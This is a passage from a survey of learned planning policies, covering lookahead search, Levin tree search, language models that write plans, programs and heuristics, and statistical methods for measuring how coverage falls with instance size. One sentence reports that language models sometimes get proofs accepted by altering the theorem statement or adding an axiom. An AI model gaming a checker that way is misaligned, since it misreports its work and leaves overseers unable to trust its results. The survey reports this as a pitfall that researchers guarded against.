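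Lifted HER averaged 62% coverage on the 2023 competition domains, the same as the GSP policy. It did better in Transport (96% against 73%) and Ferry (100% against 87%) but solved no Floortile instances. It solved 309 of the 1,000 Sokoban puzzles, fewer than half as many as the GSP policy. Search during training therefore seems most valuable in puzzles and other domains where a random run rarely achieves a useful part of the goal.

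### A short search before each decision

A policy can also use a small amount of search at every step. *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced the lookahead policies described in the previous section. These policies run a short search and choose among the states where some fact is true for the first time in that search.

The number of possible facts becomes a problem in large instances. With 488 blocks, there are 237,656 possible facts of the form "x is on y". Aichmüller and colleagues therefore use a coarser test that replaces all but one of the objects in a fact with their types. "Block 1 is on block 2" becomes "block 1 is on some block" and "some block is on block 2", and the search keeps the state if either is new. This leaves 976 possibilities. Facts that appear in the goal keep all their objects, because otherwise the search could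 discard a state that achieves part of the goal.

They also changed the network's input to include the current state once and, for each state in the lookahead, only the facts that differ from the current state. Some networks that had needed more than 24 GB of graphics memory to train now needed at most 4 GB.

| Method | Solved, of 900 | Rovers | Satellite | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without lookahead | 519 | 30% | 57% | 16% |
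| Lookahead with the original novelty test | 529 | 69% | 61% | 14% |
| Lookahead with the coarser test | 668 | 74% | 98% | 14% |
| LAMA | 586 | 87% | 100% | 49% |

LAMA and the lookahead policies had one hour per instance, and the policy without lookahead had 15 minutes. The lookahead policies were also limited to 1,000 decisions per instance. The result reported for each trained policy is the best of five tested versions, so a user could expect somewhat worse performance.

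Even so, the improvement in Rovers and Satellite is large. A jump can cover several actions, so the network doesn't have to distinguish all the states along the way. The lookahead did not help in Sokoban, because the policy cannot undo a jump that leads to a dead end. The policy also solved no Floortile instances, because training rarely produced useful examples there.

Childsnack is hard for any method that compares all actions. Just listing the actions in the initial state took up to ten minutes in the largest instances. Keeping at most 1,000 states at each depth of the lookahead raised coverage in Childsnack from 71% to 78% but lowered it in Satellite from 98% to 70%.

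### Search with a bound that depends on the policy

Greedy execution takes the policy's first choice at every step. A search can instead treat the policy as a set of probabilities and try less likely actions later. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) introduced Levin tree search (LevinTS), a best-first search that ranks a path n by

(d(n) + 1) / π(n)

and takes the lowest first. Here d(n) is the number of steps on the path and π(n) is the product of the policy's probabilities for those steps. If n* is the first solution that the search finds, it expands at most (d(n*) + 1) / π(n*) nodes.

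To prove the bound, let B be the score of the solution. When the search reaches the solution, every path it has expanded has a score of at most B, so a path with probability p contains at most B · p nodes. The probabilities of the separate branches add up to at most 1, so the branches together contain at most B nodes.

| Steps in the plan | Probability of the right action at each step | Bound on expansions |
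|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | About 170 |
| 20 | 0.99 | About 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | About 23 million |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | About 2,700 |

The search can recover from mistakes that make a greedy run fail. Suppose a policy gives the right action a probability of 100% at 29 of 30 steps but only 1% at the other. A greedy run takes the wrong action at that step and fails if it leads to a dead end, whereas LevinTS needs at most 3,100 expansions to find the plan. But the table also shows that long plans need a policy that gives the right action a very high probability at almost every step.

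LevinTS compares paths using only the policy's action probabilities in each state, so it avoids GSP's calibration problem. If GSP's scores were converted to probabilities with a softmax, adding a constant to every score in a state would not change those probabilities. LevinTS's bound on node expansions could still be enormous on the largest competition instances, whose plans have thousands of steps.

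Orseau and Lelis added a heuristic h to LevinTS to get policy-guided heuristic search (PHS). Its simplest version uses the score (g + h) / π, where g is the cost of the path so far and π is the probability the policy assigns to that path. If h is admissible, the bound is at least as good as the LevinTS bound. A more aggressive version, PHS*, also uses h to estimate how much further the probability will fall before the goal, but the improved bound no longer holds. They also proved that no search algorithm can do much better than the LevinTS bound on every problem if the policy is its only information.

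PHS* was the only method in the experiments that solved every test instance across Sokoban, The Witness and the 24-puzzle. In Sokoban it expanded 1,522 nodes on average, compared with 2,640 for LevinTS and 3,729 for WA* with w = 1.5. These searches evaluated nodes in batches of 32. With the same batch size, GSP's WA* expanded 972. In the 24-puzzle, LevinTS solved only 9 of 1,000 instances. PHS* and WA* solved them all, but the plans from PHS* averaged 224 moves and those from WA* 130. The guarantees limit the amount of search but do not cover plan quality.

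Rerooted Levin tree search, a later algorithm, reduces the penalty for several uncertain decisions in one plan. If the policy gives the right action a probability of 1% at four separate steps, the LevinTS bound contains a factor of 100⁴, or 100 million. The rerooted version in effect starts a new search at every node and divides the effort among these searches. If the searches that start just after each difficult decision get enough effort, the bound depends on the hardest stretch between two of these points instead of on the product of all four factors.

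*Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) divided search effort using a learned heuristic and clusters of closely connected states. In a grid version of the travelling salesman problem, where revisiting a city makes the instance unsolvable, the method combining both needed an average of 56 expansions, compared with 180,381 for WA*. In Sokoban, WA* needed fewer expansions (1,201 against 1,736) and found shorter plans.

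## Language models that write plans, policies or heuristics

The networks in the last two sections need separate training for each domain. A large language model has already learned from vast amounts of text and code, so it may need only a description of the domain and a few examples to write a plan for one instance, a program that solves the whole domain without search, or a heuristic for a search to use. A program or heuristic can be reused across the domain, but the model must write a new plan for each instance.

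### Asking for a plan

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight of the ten competition domains. They generated 360 new instances of roughly competition size, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each model received one prompt per instance, written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The planner LAMA-first had 30 minutes per instance.

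The researchers then replaced every name in the domains and instances with a random string. This doesn't affect LAMA, but it means a language model can no longer get hints from words like "spanner". The table shows how many of 45 instances each model solved, first with ordinary names and then with obscured ones.

| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 / 12 | 21 / 28 | 19 / 3 |
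| Childsnack | 18 | 38 / 33 | 38 / 25 | 33 / 28 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 / 3 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 0 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 / 28 | 23 / 9 | 27 / 14 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 / 10 | 6 / 8 | 9 / 5 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 / 7 | 9 / 5 | 10 / 0 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 / 38 | 30 / 39 | 38 / 34 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 / 21 | 22 / 27 | 16 / 9 |
| Total | 204 | 205 / 152 | 155 / 146 | 157 / 93 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA overall because of Childsnack and Spanner, which have simple strategies that LAMA does not find. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 instances and GPT-5 solved 122. When the names were obscured, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer instances and DeepSeek R1 solved two fifths fewer. Gemini solved almost the same number, but used many more reasoning tokens on the instances it solved.

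Some of the correct plans had more than 500 steps. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right would complete a 500-step plan only 61% of the time, so these models must be very reliable on some instances. They are also expensive. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, or 14 cents per prompt, while LAMA needed one processor core.

These results date from November 2025 and probably understate what newer models can do. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models, but only small ones with up to 27 billion parameters, and on separate planning questions instead of whole plans. A statistical analysis of the answers suggested two distinct abilities. One is telling which actions are applicable and what they change, which improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The other is telling which facts are reachable and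 which are landmarks, the kind of information LAMA's heuristics provide, and it barely improved with either.

Huang and colleagues also had the models imitate a search by keeping files of frontier states, visited states and dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use this setup, overall accuracy was no higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### Transformers trained on plans

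Other researchers have trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, specifically on plans. Plansformer starts from a pretrained model. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (2026) describes PlanGPT as a GPT-2-style model built from scratch to learn a general policy. Both generate a plan as a sequence of actions without explicitly computing the state after each one.

Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, trained much smaller models to predict the next state instead. They describe a state by running colour refinement and counting the nodes of each colour, which gives a vector of the same length for any number of objects. The model predicts the vector of the next state on the way to the goal. The planner lists the actual successors of the current state and moves to the one whose vector is closest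 to the prediction. The table shows success on instances larger than those in training, such as 9 to 17 blocks after training on 4 to 7.

| Domain | PlanGPT | Newer transformer trained to ignore object names | Best next-state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0% | 13% | 50% |
| Gripper | 0% | 79% | 42% |
| VisitAll | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| Logistics | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Plansformer also solved none of these instances, though its training had included only Blocksworld.

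Predicting states therefore generalised better than predicting actions in two of the four domains. But much of the gain seems to come from the colour counts. With vectors that had a fixed slot for each object instead, the next-state models solved at most 16% of the larger instances in VisitAll and none in the other domains. The method is also closer to a policy than the term "transition model" suggests, because the planner is given the effects of every action and uses the network only to choose a successor state.

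### Asking for a program

A program for the whole domain needs no further calls to the language model. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, obtained such programs from GPT-4 as follows:

1. Give the model the domain and two training instances, and ask for a short summary.
2. State that a simple strategy without search exists, and ask for it.
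3. Ask for a Python function that takes the objects, initial state and goal and returns a plan.
4. Run the function on the training instances. If it fails, return the error and ask for a correction, up to four times.

The error message may report a crash, a run of more than 30 seconds, a badly written action, or a plan that doesn't work. In the last case, it includes the step that failed and the missing precondition. The table shows average success over ten repetitions, with 30 test instances each. PG3 is the rule learner of Yang and colleagues.

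| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-4 without error messages | GPT-4 without meaningful names | PG3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 90% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Ferry | 80% | 26% | 0% | 100% |
| Forest | 100% | 62% | 11% | 100% |
| Gripper | 90% | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| Heavy | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Miconic | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Spanner | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Error messages raised the average over the seven domains from 24% to 62%. In Spanner, GPT-4's strategies usually ignored the one-way corridor. In Heavy, the agent has to pack the heaviest item first. PG3's rules can't express "heavier than every other item", but a Python program can easily find the heaviest item.

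The averages don't show that nearly every program either solved all the training and test instances or failed on at least one training instance and all the test instances. In these domains, a program's results on the training instances were therefore a good indication of whether it would solve the test instances.

Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, correct the strategy before any code is written. The language model writes pseudocode, then follows it to produce plans for six small instances. If a plan fails, the model has to find and revise the faulty part of the pseudocode. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the best version of this method solved an average of 82% of the test instances across 17 domains, compared with 56% for Silver's method with the same model.

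Greedy best-first search with the classical heuristic h_FF solved 95% of instances within the same 45 seconds per instance, so search still had higher coverage. On instances that both approaches solved, the best programs were faster in 97% of cases, and their plans were only 10% longer on average. In 14 domains, at least one of three programs solved every test instance. Stein and colleagues checked by hand that these programs solve every instance their domain's generator can produce.

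Writing the programs for all 17 domains cost about $5.50, or 32 cents per domain. That is less than the price of three GPT-5 plans in the earlier test, though the models and their prices differ.

The researchers also tested whether the models had simply recalled the programs from training data. They gave seven domains new but sensible names; in one, the ferry became a squirrel carrying nuts between trees. GPT-4o's average stayed at 76% with these names but fell to 35% with meaningless ones such as "action_1". The method can evidently handle an unfamiliar description, but it relies on the names to convey what the actions do.

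Stein and colleagues later produced the Lean proofs mentioned in the section on learned rules. GPT-5.6-Sol took 9 to 54 minutes per domain to write a program and prove it correct. In Rovers, the best program from the 2025 DeepSeek experiments solved 60% of the test instances, whereas the new program is proved correct for every valid instance. However, the researchers gave the model strategies that they had checked and sometimes revised, along with a list of facts that hold in every reachable state. They also had to ensure that the model proved the intended theorem, because language models sometimes get a proof accepted by changing the theorem statement or adding an axiom.

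### Asking for rules and returning counterexamples

In the 2026 workshop paper *Prompt, Prove, Patch*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.5 write reactive policies instead of programs. The policies have the same form as the learned rules of Francès and colleagues, but their features can chain different relations. In Logistics, for example, a feature can test whether a package is in its destination city.

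A checker explores every state that the policy can reach in the training instances. If the policy fails, the checker returns either a loop, which violates acyclicity, or a state where no rule permits a step, which violates closedness. The checker does not look for dead ends directly, but a policy that enters one must eventually stop or loop. The language model then revises the rules and features. This took one round in Ferry and 329 in Floortile.

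The final policies solved 1,370 of 1,410 new test instances from 15 domains, while LAMA solved 1,207. Almost all of LAMA's failures were in Floortile, Goldminer and Childsnack. In Floortile, the policy solved all 100 instances and LAMA solved none. All 40 of the policies' failures were in Driverlog, where LAMA solved every instance. The features can measure the distance from a group of drivers to a group of destinations, but not from each driver to their own destination.

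The test instances were larger than the training instances but much smaller than the hardest ones in the 2023 competition. Blocksworld, for example, had at most 24 blocks. The checker's proofs cover only the training instances, so they provide no guarantee at larger sizes.

### Asking for a heuristic

Sokoban has no known simple strategy that a program could implement, but a heuristic can still help. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, send a language model the same prompt 25 times per domain, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. The prompt contains the domain, two training instances and example heuristics for Gripper and Logistics. Each answer is a Python function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. The researchers run greedy best-first search with each function on the training instances and keep the function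 that solves the most, breaking ties by speed.

| Domain (90 instances each) | h_FF, same planner | DeepSeek R1's heuristic | Learned heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 66 | 72 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 22 | 31 |
| Floortile | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 32 | 37 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 | 38 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 | 73 |
| Transport | 29 | 59 | 28 |
| Total | 243 | 373 | 371 |

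The totals are nearly equal, even though DeepSeek's heuristics run in a slow Python planner meant for teaching and the learned heuristic, which uses colour refinement, runs in a fast C++ planner. The best classical heuristic in the C++ planner solved 324 instances. The study did not include LAMA, which solved about 400 instances from the same eight domains in the comparison with GSP, under somewhat different limits.

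DeepSeek R1 also solved 44% of the instances in the whole-plan test by writing plans directly. Search with the heuristics it wrote solved 52% of the competition instances, which are similar in size. Search helped most in Miconic (100% against 60%), Blocksworld and Transport. In Childsnack, writing plans directly solved 73% of instances, against 24% with search.

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies a similar method to problems with numerical quantities and reports that it performs about as well as leading numeric planners in many cases.

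DeepSeek's Blocksworld heuristic can guide search well even when its estimates are very inaccurate. For each block that is not directly on its correct support, it adds 2, plus 2 more for every block above it. For the ten-block reversal discussed earlier, this gives 110, although the shortest plan has 20 actions when picking up and putting down count separately. But each action in that plan lowers the estimate, and no alternative lowers it as much, so greedy search goes straight to the goal.

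### What happens when the code is wrong

The same heuristic can also mislead an agent. Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have B on the table with A on top of it. The initial estimate is 4. It falls to 3 when the agent picks up A, then rises to 4 whether the agent puts A on the table or back on B. An agent that always moved to the state with the lowest estimate might pick up A and put it back forever. Greedy best-first search has already visited the initial state, so it tries putting A on the table next and finds a shortest plan.

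A faulty program has no such protection and may crash, run forever or return a plan that does not work. A plan validator or a time limit reveals the failure, and the user can then run an ordinary planner. If that planner is complete, it is still guaranteed to find a plan, given enough time and memory.

A poor heuristic is harder to notice because any plan the search returns is still valid. The search takes longer and may exceed its limit. In Floortile, the search solved four instances with DeepSeek's heuristic and ten with h_FF, but a user who ran only DeepSeek's would not know whether the heuristic was poor or the domain was hard.

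The search also remains complete only if the heuristic never makes it discard a solvable state. Many planners discard any state with an infinite estimate. Corrêa and colleagues prompt the model for a heuristic that gives finite values in solvable states, but their method does not verify this for every instance. DeepSeek's Spanner heuristic looks for an agent named "bob", as in the training instances, and returns infinity if it finds none. If someone renamed the agent, a planner that discards states with infinite estimates would report that a solvable instance has no plan.

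## Measuring how a policy's success falls as instances grow

Most of the results so far average coverage over small and large instances in each domain, but anyone deciding whether a policy can replace search needs its coverage at the sizes they have to solve. The policy's success rate, the compute needed to run it and the compute needed to search all change with instance size, and all three appear in the break-even formula from the first section.

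Competition test sets are poorly suited to measuring how a policy's success falls as instances grow. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, a 2025 paper by Gros, Müller and colleagues, illustrates this with a Blocksworld policy they trained using Ståhlberg and colleagues' method. On the 2023 competition set, the policy's coverage was either 0% or 100% at almost every size. The set's 90 instances range from 5 to 488 blocks, with large gaps between sizes, and no other result is possible at a size with only one instance. When the researchers generated many new instances at each size, they found that coverage declined gradually as size increased.

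### Testing one size at a time

Gros and colleagues define the size of an instance as its number of objects. Existing instance generators don't accept this number as an input. The Childsnack generator, for example, takes the numbers of children (v₁), trays (v₂) and sandwiches (v₃). It adds three tables, plus one portion of bread and one of filling for each child, and it requires at least as many sandwiches as children. An instance of size n therefore has to satisfy

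n = 3v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + 3, with v₁ ≤ v₃

A constraint solver lists all the settings that give the required size, and the procedure picks one uniformly at random. It also draws random values for settings that don't affect the size, such as the share of children with allergies.

The evaluation begins with the smallest possible instances and works upwards:

1. Generate a random instance of the current size and run the policy on it with a step limit.
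2. Repeat until the estimate of coverage at this size is precise enough.
3. Move on to the next size, unless coverage has been below 30% at two sizes in a row.

A policy's "Scale" score is the largest size it reaches before this happens. A second score adds up the coverages at all sizes, which distinguishes a policy that solves nearly every instance up to its limit from one whose coverage drops well before it.

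### How many runs each size needs

Suppose the policy's true coverage at some size is p, and the estimate should be within a margin h of it. Yaacoub, Goldsman and colleagues, in *Tandem-width Sequential Confidence Intervals for a Bernoulli Proportion*, give the standard formula for the number of runs:

p(1 − p) · (z/h)²

Here z depends on the confidence level and is about 1.645 for 90%.

| True coverage | Runs for a margin of 10 points | Runs for a margin of 5 points |
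|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 | 271 |
| 70% | 57 | 228 |
| 90% | 25 | 98 |
| 99% | 3 | 11 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. Gros and colleagues used a margin of 5 percentage points, so measuring a policy whose coverage is near 50% at each of sixty instance sizes would take over 16,000 runs.

The formula fails in the last row, since three runs cannot establish that a policy succeeds 99% of the time. The formula approximates the distribution of outcomes with a bell curve, which fits badly when nearly all outcomes are the same.

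If a policy never fails in testing, we can still calculate an exact upper limit on its failure rate. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in N independent runs is (1 − f)ᴺ. With 90 runs, this chance is 5% when f is about 3.3%. So GSP's policy for Blocksworld, which solved all 90 test instances, could still fail on up to about 3.3% of similar instances, at 95% confidence. The limit is 9.5% after 30 runs without a failure and 95% after a single success, so one competition instance at a given size provides little information about a policy's success rate at that size.

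Even the 3% figure favors the policy, because it treats the 90 instances as random draws from one distribution. The competition instances get steadily larger, and failures are probably most common among the largest, so the failure rate on those could be much higher than the bound on the average.

### When the outcomes decide when to stop

The number of runs in the table depends on p, which nobody knows in advance. Gros and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval after every run, using the spread of the outcomes so far, and stop once the interval extends no more than 5 points in either direction.

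This goes wrong if the early outcomes are identical, because their spread, and therefore the width of the interval, is then zero. Yaacoub and colleagues point out that the simplest rule of this kind always stops after one run. The Student's t-interval that Gros and colleagues use needs at least two runs, but two are not much better. If true coverage is 90%, the first two runs have the same outcome 82% of the time, and the estimate is then almost always 100%. If true coverage is 50%, both runs fail 25% of the time, and the estimate is then 0%. Estimates of 0% at two sizes in a row would end the whole evaluation.

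A minimum number of runs makes this less likely, although the published pseudocode doesn't include one. Even with a minimum of ten, a policy with 90% coverage has a 35% chance of succeeding on all ten.

The rule also tends to stop when the outcomes happen to look more uniform than they are, so its intervals miss the true value too often. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) explain that rules of this type reach their stated confidence only in the limit as the margin shrinks to zero. They calculated the actual confidence of a closely related rule at the settings Gros and colleagues chose, a margin of 5 points and 90% confidence, and found that it was below 90% for some values of p.

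The remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact for any p, with enough runs for the worst case of 50% coverage. These settings require roughly 290 runs at every size, slightly more than the 271 in the table but about three times the 98 that the formula gives at 90% coverage.

Even with a sound method, if each of sixty sizes has a 90% confidence interval, up to six of the intervals can be expected to miss the true value. A dip at a single size therefore means little, but the general downward trend is much more reliable.

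### The curve depends on the generator

More runs reduce random error, but every run uses an instance from the same generator. In Childsnack, 28 settings with at least one child and one tray give an instance with 20 objects. Thirteen of them have only one child, and one has four. At this size the policy is therefore tested mostly on instances with few children and plenty of spare trays or sandwiches. Its coverage could be quite different if every instance had four children.

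*Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) made it easier to test such cases. A user describes the instances they want in first-order logic, and a language model writes a generator for them. Automatic tests return any errors to the language model, and every instance must pass a final check before use. With no extra restrictions, this method produced a Blocksworld generator whose instances vary widely in number of towers, whereas the competition's generator favours a small number.

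The researchers then compared a graph neural network policy with a program that a language model wrote using Stein and colleagues' method. They tested both on Satellite, with 50 instances at each of ten sizes between 10 and 100 objects. On unrestricted instances, both had 80% to 100% coverage. On instances where every satellite starts with one of its instruments switched on, the network's coverage stayed near 100%, but the program's fell sharply. The program has a bug that can make it fail if an instrument is already on, and the instances used to develop it did not include this situation.

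Instances can also be easier than their size suggests, so the number of objects is a convenient measure of size but not of difficulty. When two small language models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, wrote plans directly for Transport instances, the coverage of both quickly fell towards zero as the instances grew. A second test used instances of the same sizes, but with only one package to deliver, a vehicle already beside it, and a destination one or two roads away. These instances can be solved in three or four actions, and most of their objects are irrelevant. GPT-5.4-mini solved over 75% of them at every size, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed below 50%.

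### Choosing a version of the network on ever larger instances

Each pass through the training data changes a neural network's weights, so training produces many versions of the network, called checkpoints. Researchers usually choose between them using a fixed set of validation instances that are slightly larger than the training instances. In Transport, for example, Gros and colleagues trained on instances with 8 to 15 objects and validated on 12 instances with 16 to 18 objects. Once several checkpoints solve all 12, coverage on this set cannot distinguish between them, even if only one would also work on instances with 60 objects.

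*Dynamic validation* generates increasingly large instances until the policy solves too few of them. After each pass through the training data, it starts one object above the largest training size and runs the policy on ten instances per size. It stops when coverage, the share of instances solved, falls below 30%. The checkpoint's score is the sum of the coverages, so a checkpoint that solves 100%, 90%, 60% and 20% at four successive sizes scores 2.7.

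The researchers compared this with two ways of using a fixed set. One measures how far the network's predictions are from an optimal planner's (the loss), and the other measures coverage. All three methods chose from the same training runs, so any difference in the results comes from the choice of checkpoint. The table shows the largest size that each chosen policy reached:

| Domain | Fixed set, by loss | Fixed set, by coverage | Dynamic validation |
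|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Childsnack | 67 | 54 | 95 |
| Ferry | 107 | 57 | 148 |
| Gripper | 40 | 27 | 74 |
| Logistics | 13 | 15 | 29 |
| Rovers | 15 | 27 | 32 |
| Satellite | 25 | 27 | 32 |
| Transport | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Visitall | 64 | 196 | 484 |

In Transport, training produced a policy that worked up to size 67, but the usual fixed-set methods picked checkpoints that reached only 23 and 37. When a policy fails on large instances, the same training run may therefore have produced a better checkpoint that wasn't selected. Better selection helped much less in Blocksworld, where choosing by loss already worked well. Neither fixed-set method was consistently better than the other.

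One would expect dynamic validation to have some advantage, because it selects for almost the same quantity that the evaluation measures, using the same generators. This is not a flaw if the user wants to solve larger instances from those generators. Dynamic validation took about eight times as long as measuring coverage on the fixed set, but it adds time only during training.

Policies chosen by dynamic validation also found plans of equal or shorter average length in every domain except Satellite. Each average covers only the instances the policy solved, and these policies solved more of the large ones, so the averages probably understate their advantage in plan length.

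### Scoring actions instead of successor states

The policies in these experiments score every state reachable in one action, and in large instances there may be thousands of these states. A network that scores actions, like GSP's, needs only one pass over the current state. GSP uses the encoding of Ståhlberg and Geffner, in which the input includes each action's name and arguments but not its effects, so the network has to learn the effects.

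*Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Müller, Oster and colleagues, 2026), which has the same main title as the 2025 paper, measured the difference in speed by running untrained networks on random states from ten domains, with up to 100 objects. On average across the domains, the state-value policies took 4 to 18 times as long as the Q-value policies, depending on the network architecture. With the R-GNN, the difference was large in Rovers (7.1 hours against 1.4) but small in Blocksworld (0.6 hours against 0.5), probably because few actions are applicable when there are few towers.

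However, Q-value policies trained only to match optimal plans did badly on larger instances, as mentioned earlier, and the loss function shows why. For each state s on a plan, with a remaining cost of h*(s), the loss was

|h*(s) − Q(s, a*)|

where a* is the action in the plan. No other action appears in this formula. A network that ignores the actions and gives all of them the value h*(s) has a loss of zero, but its policy is no better than choosing at random. A state-value network cannot do this, because successive states on a plan have different remaining costs.

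The trained networks came close to this useless solution. The R-GNN's average error for the planner's action was only 0.54, but the other actions' scores differed from that action's score by an average of 0.71. The differences that should determine the policy's choice were hardly larger than the errors.

Müller, Oster and colleagues fixed this with an extra term, or regulariser, that penalises low scores for the other actions:

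sum over all actions a other than a* of max(0, B − Q(s, a))

In the simpler version, B is h*(s) + 1. If a state is five steps from the goal, the planner's action should score 5 and every other action at least 6. Any other action that scores 5.2 adds a penalty of 0.8, and one that scores 9 adds none.

Some of the other actions may be just as good as the planner's, so their correct score is also 5. The regulariser makes these scores too high, but the policy still picks an optimal action, because the planner's action is optimal and still has the lowest score.

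The second version raises B when an admissible heuristic proves that an action is worse than that. If reaching the goal through the action must cost at least 8, B is 8. If the heuristic shows that the action leads to a dead end, B is 1,120, far above the length of any plan in the training data. The heuristic gave a higher bound than the simple version did for 17% of the other actions.

| Domain | State-value policy | Q-value policy, plain | Q-value policy, regularised |
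|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 5 | 55 |
| Childsnack | 71 | 16 | 100 |
| Ferry | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Floortile | 8 | 8 | 62 |
| Gripper | 100 | 36 | 100 |
| Logistics | 47 | 50 | 100 |
| Rovers | 53 | 36 | 100 |
| Satellite | 50 | 37 | 100 |
| Transport | 72 | 46 | 100 |
| Visitall | 256 | 256 | 961 |

(The table shows the largest size each R-GNN policy reached, using the second version of the regulariser. Testing stopped at size 100, or at 1,000 in Visitall.)

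These policies were limited by steps, not time, so the improvement comes from better choices rather than faster ones. All the policies in the table benefited from dynamic validation.

The step limit probably explains the modest result in Blocksworld. The limit was 100 plus the number of objects, or 155 steps for 55 blocks. On the competition instances, where the researchers limited time instead, the same policy solved 71 of 90, and its plans averaged 232 steps. Only 60 of the 90 are easy or medium, so the policy solved at least 11 hard instances, which have 160 blocks or more. If success falls at 55 blocks, the reason may therefore be that plans become too long for the limit, even if the policy would still have reached the goal with more steps.

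### A good result in Logistics

The regularised policy reached the maximum size in Logistics, with an average coverage of just under 90% over all sizes. Müller, Oster and colleagues do not explain this result, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that Logistics requires distinctions beyond C2, which bounds what these networks can represent. The bound means that the network must treat certain pairs of states alike, but it does not determine how often a policy will meet them. Such pairs were rare in the instances that Drexler and colleagues examined. The policy was also not allowed to revisit states, and this restriction can help it recover from some wrong choices.

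Aichmüller and colleagues also tested a policy that scores actions with an R-GNN, but theirs solved only 25 of 100 Logistics instances with 60 to 120 objects. They trained it by reinforcement learning instead of on optimal plans, used training instances with at most 26 objects instead of 40, and drew the test instances from a different set. Any of these differences could explain the lower coverage. The two results show that neither the architecture nor the C2 limit is enough to predict a policy's coverage in a domain.

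### One minute against LAMA-first

Müller, Oster and colleagues also compared their policies with LAMA-first on seven of the competition domains. Each method had one minute and 8 GB of memory per instance on the same processor, without a graphics card. The last column of the table shows LAMA's results from Aichmüller and colleagues' tests, which allowed an hour and 90 GB on different hardware.

| Domain | State-value policy | Regularised Q-value policy | LAMA-first, one minute | LAMA, one hour |
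|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 48% | 79% | 57% | 63% |
| Childsnack | 6% | 54% | 35% | 40% |
| Ferry | 54% | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| Floortile | 0% | 38% | 17% | 17% |
| Rovers | 24% | 38% | 58% | 87% |
| Satellite | 32% | 67% | 86% | 100% |
| Transport | 24% | 74% | 64% | 80% |
| Average | 27.0% | 59.7% | 54.9% | 67.0% |

With one minute per instance, the policy solved slightly more instances than LAMA-first on average, and more than twice as many as the state-value policy. In Ferry, where the policy and LAMA-first had the same coverage, the policy's plans were shorter, averaging about 120 steps against LAMA-first's 150.

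The comparison depends heavily on the time limit. With an hour, LAMA's average rises to 67%, with the largest gain in Rovers. The policy might also solve more instances if given an hour, but nobody has tested this. The policy is competitive for a user who needs a plan within a minute, but someone who can wait an hour has less reason to train one, except in domains like Blocksworld, Childsnack and Floortile, where the policy solved more in one minute than LAMA did in an hour.

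The choice of domains also affects the average. The researchers left out Miconic and Spanner because every policy solved all of their instances in the scaling tests, and Sokoban because its generator rarely produces a solvable instance. Including Spanner would probably have increased the policy's lead, because LAMA does poorly there, while including Sokoban would probably have reduced it, because no learned policy has yet matched LAMA there.

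LAMA-first was clearly ahead in Rovers and Satellite. The C2 limit is a plausible cause, since Aichmüller and colleagues' lookahead policies get around some of it and did much better in both domains. Müller, Oster and colleagues did not test this explanation. The competition instances are also far larger than those in the scaling tests, with up to 596 objects in Rovers and 402 in Satellite, compared with at most 100. The policy reached 100 objects in both domains, but its coverage averaged only about 70% up to that size.

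## Testing and verifying a trained policy

A policy with 99% coverage at some size fails on one instance in a hundred, and the average does not show which one or why. Coverage also tests each instance only from its initial state. Researchers have therefore borrowed two methods from software engineering: testing, which looks for particular failures, and verification, which tries to prove that a certain kind of failure cannot happen. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 papers on the subject from 2018 to early 2023, more than half of them published since the start of 2022.

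### What counts as a bug

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, define a bug as a state from which some other policy would do better. In classical planning, this means that the policy either fails although a plan exists or reaches the goal at a higher cost than necessary. Let cπ(s) be the cost of the policy's plan from state s, or infinity if the policy never reaches the goal, and let h*(s) be the least possible cost. Then s is a bug if

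cπ(s) > h*(s)

A failure from a dead end is not a bug, because no policy could have succeeded there.

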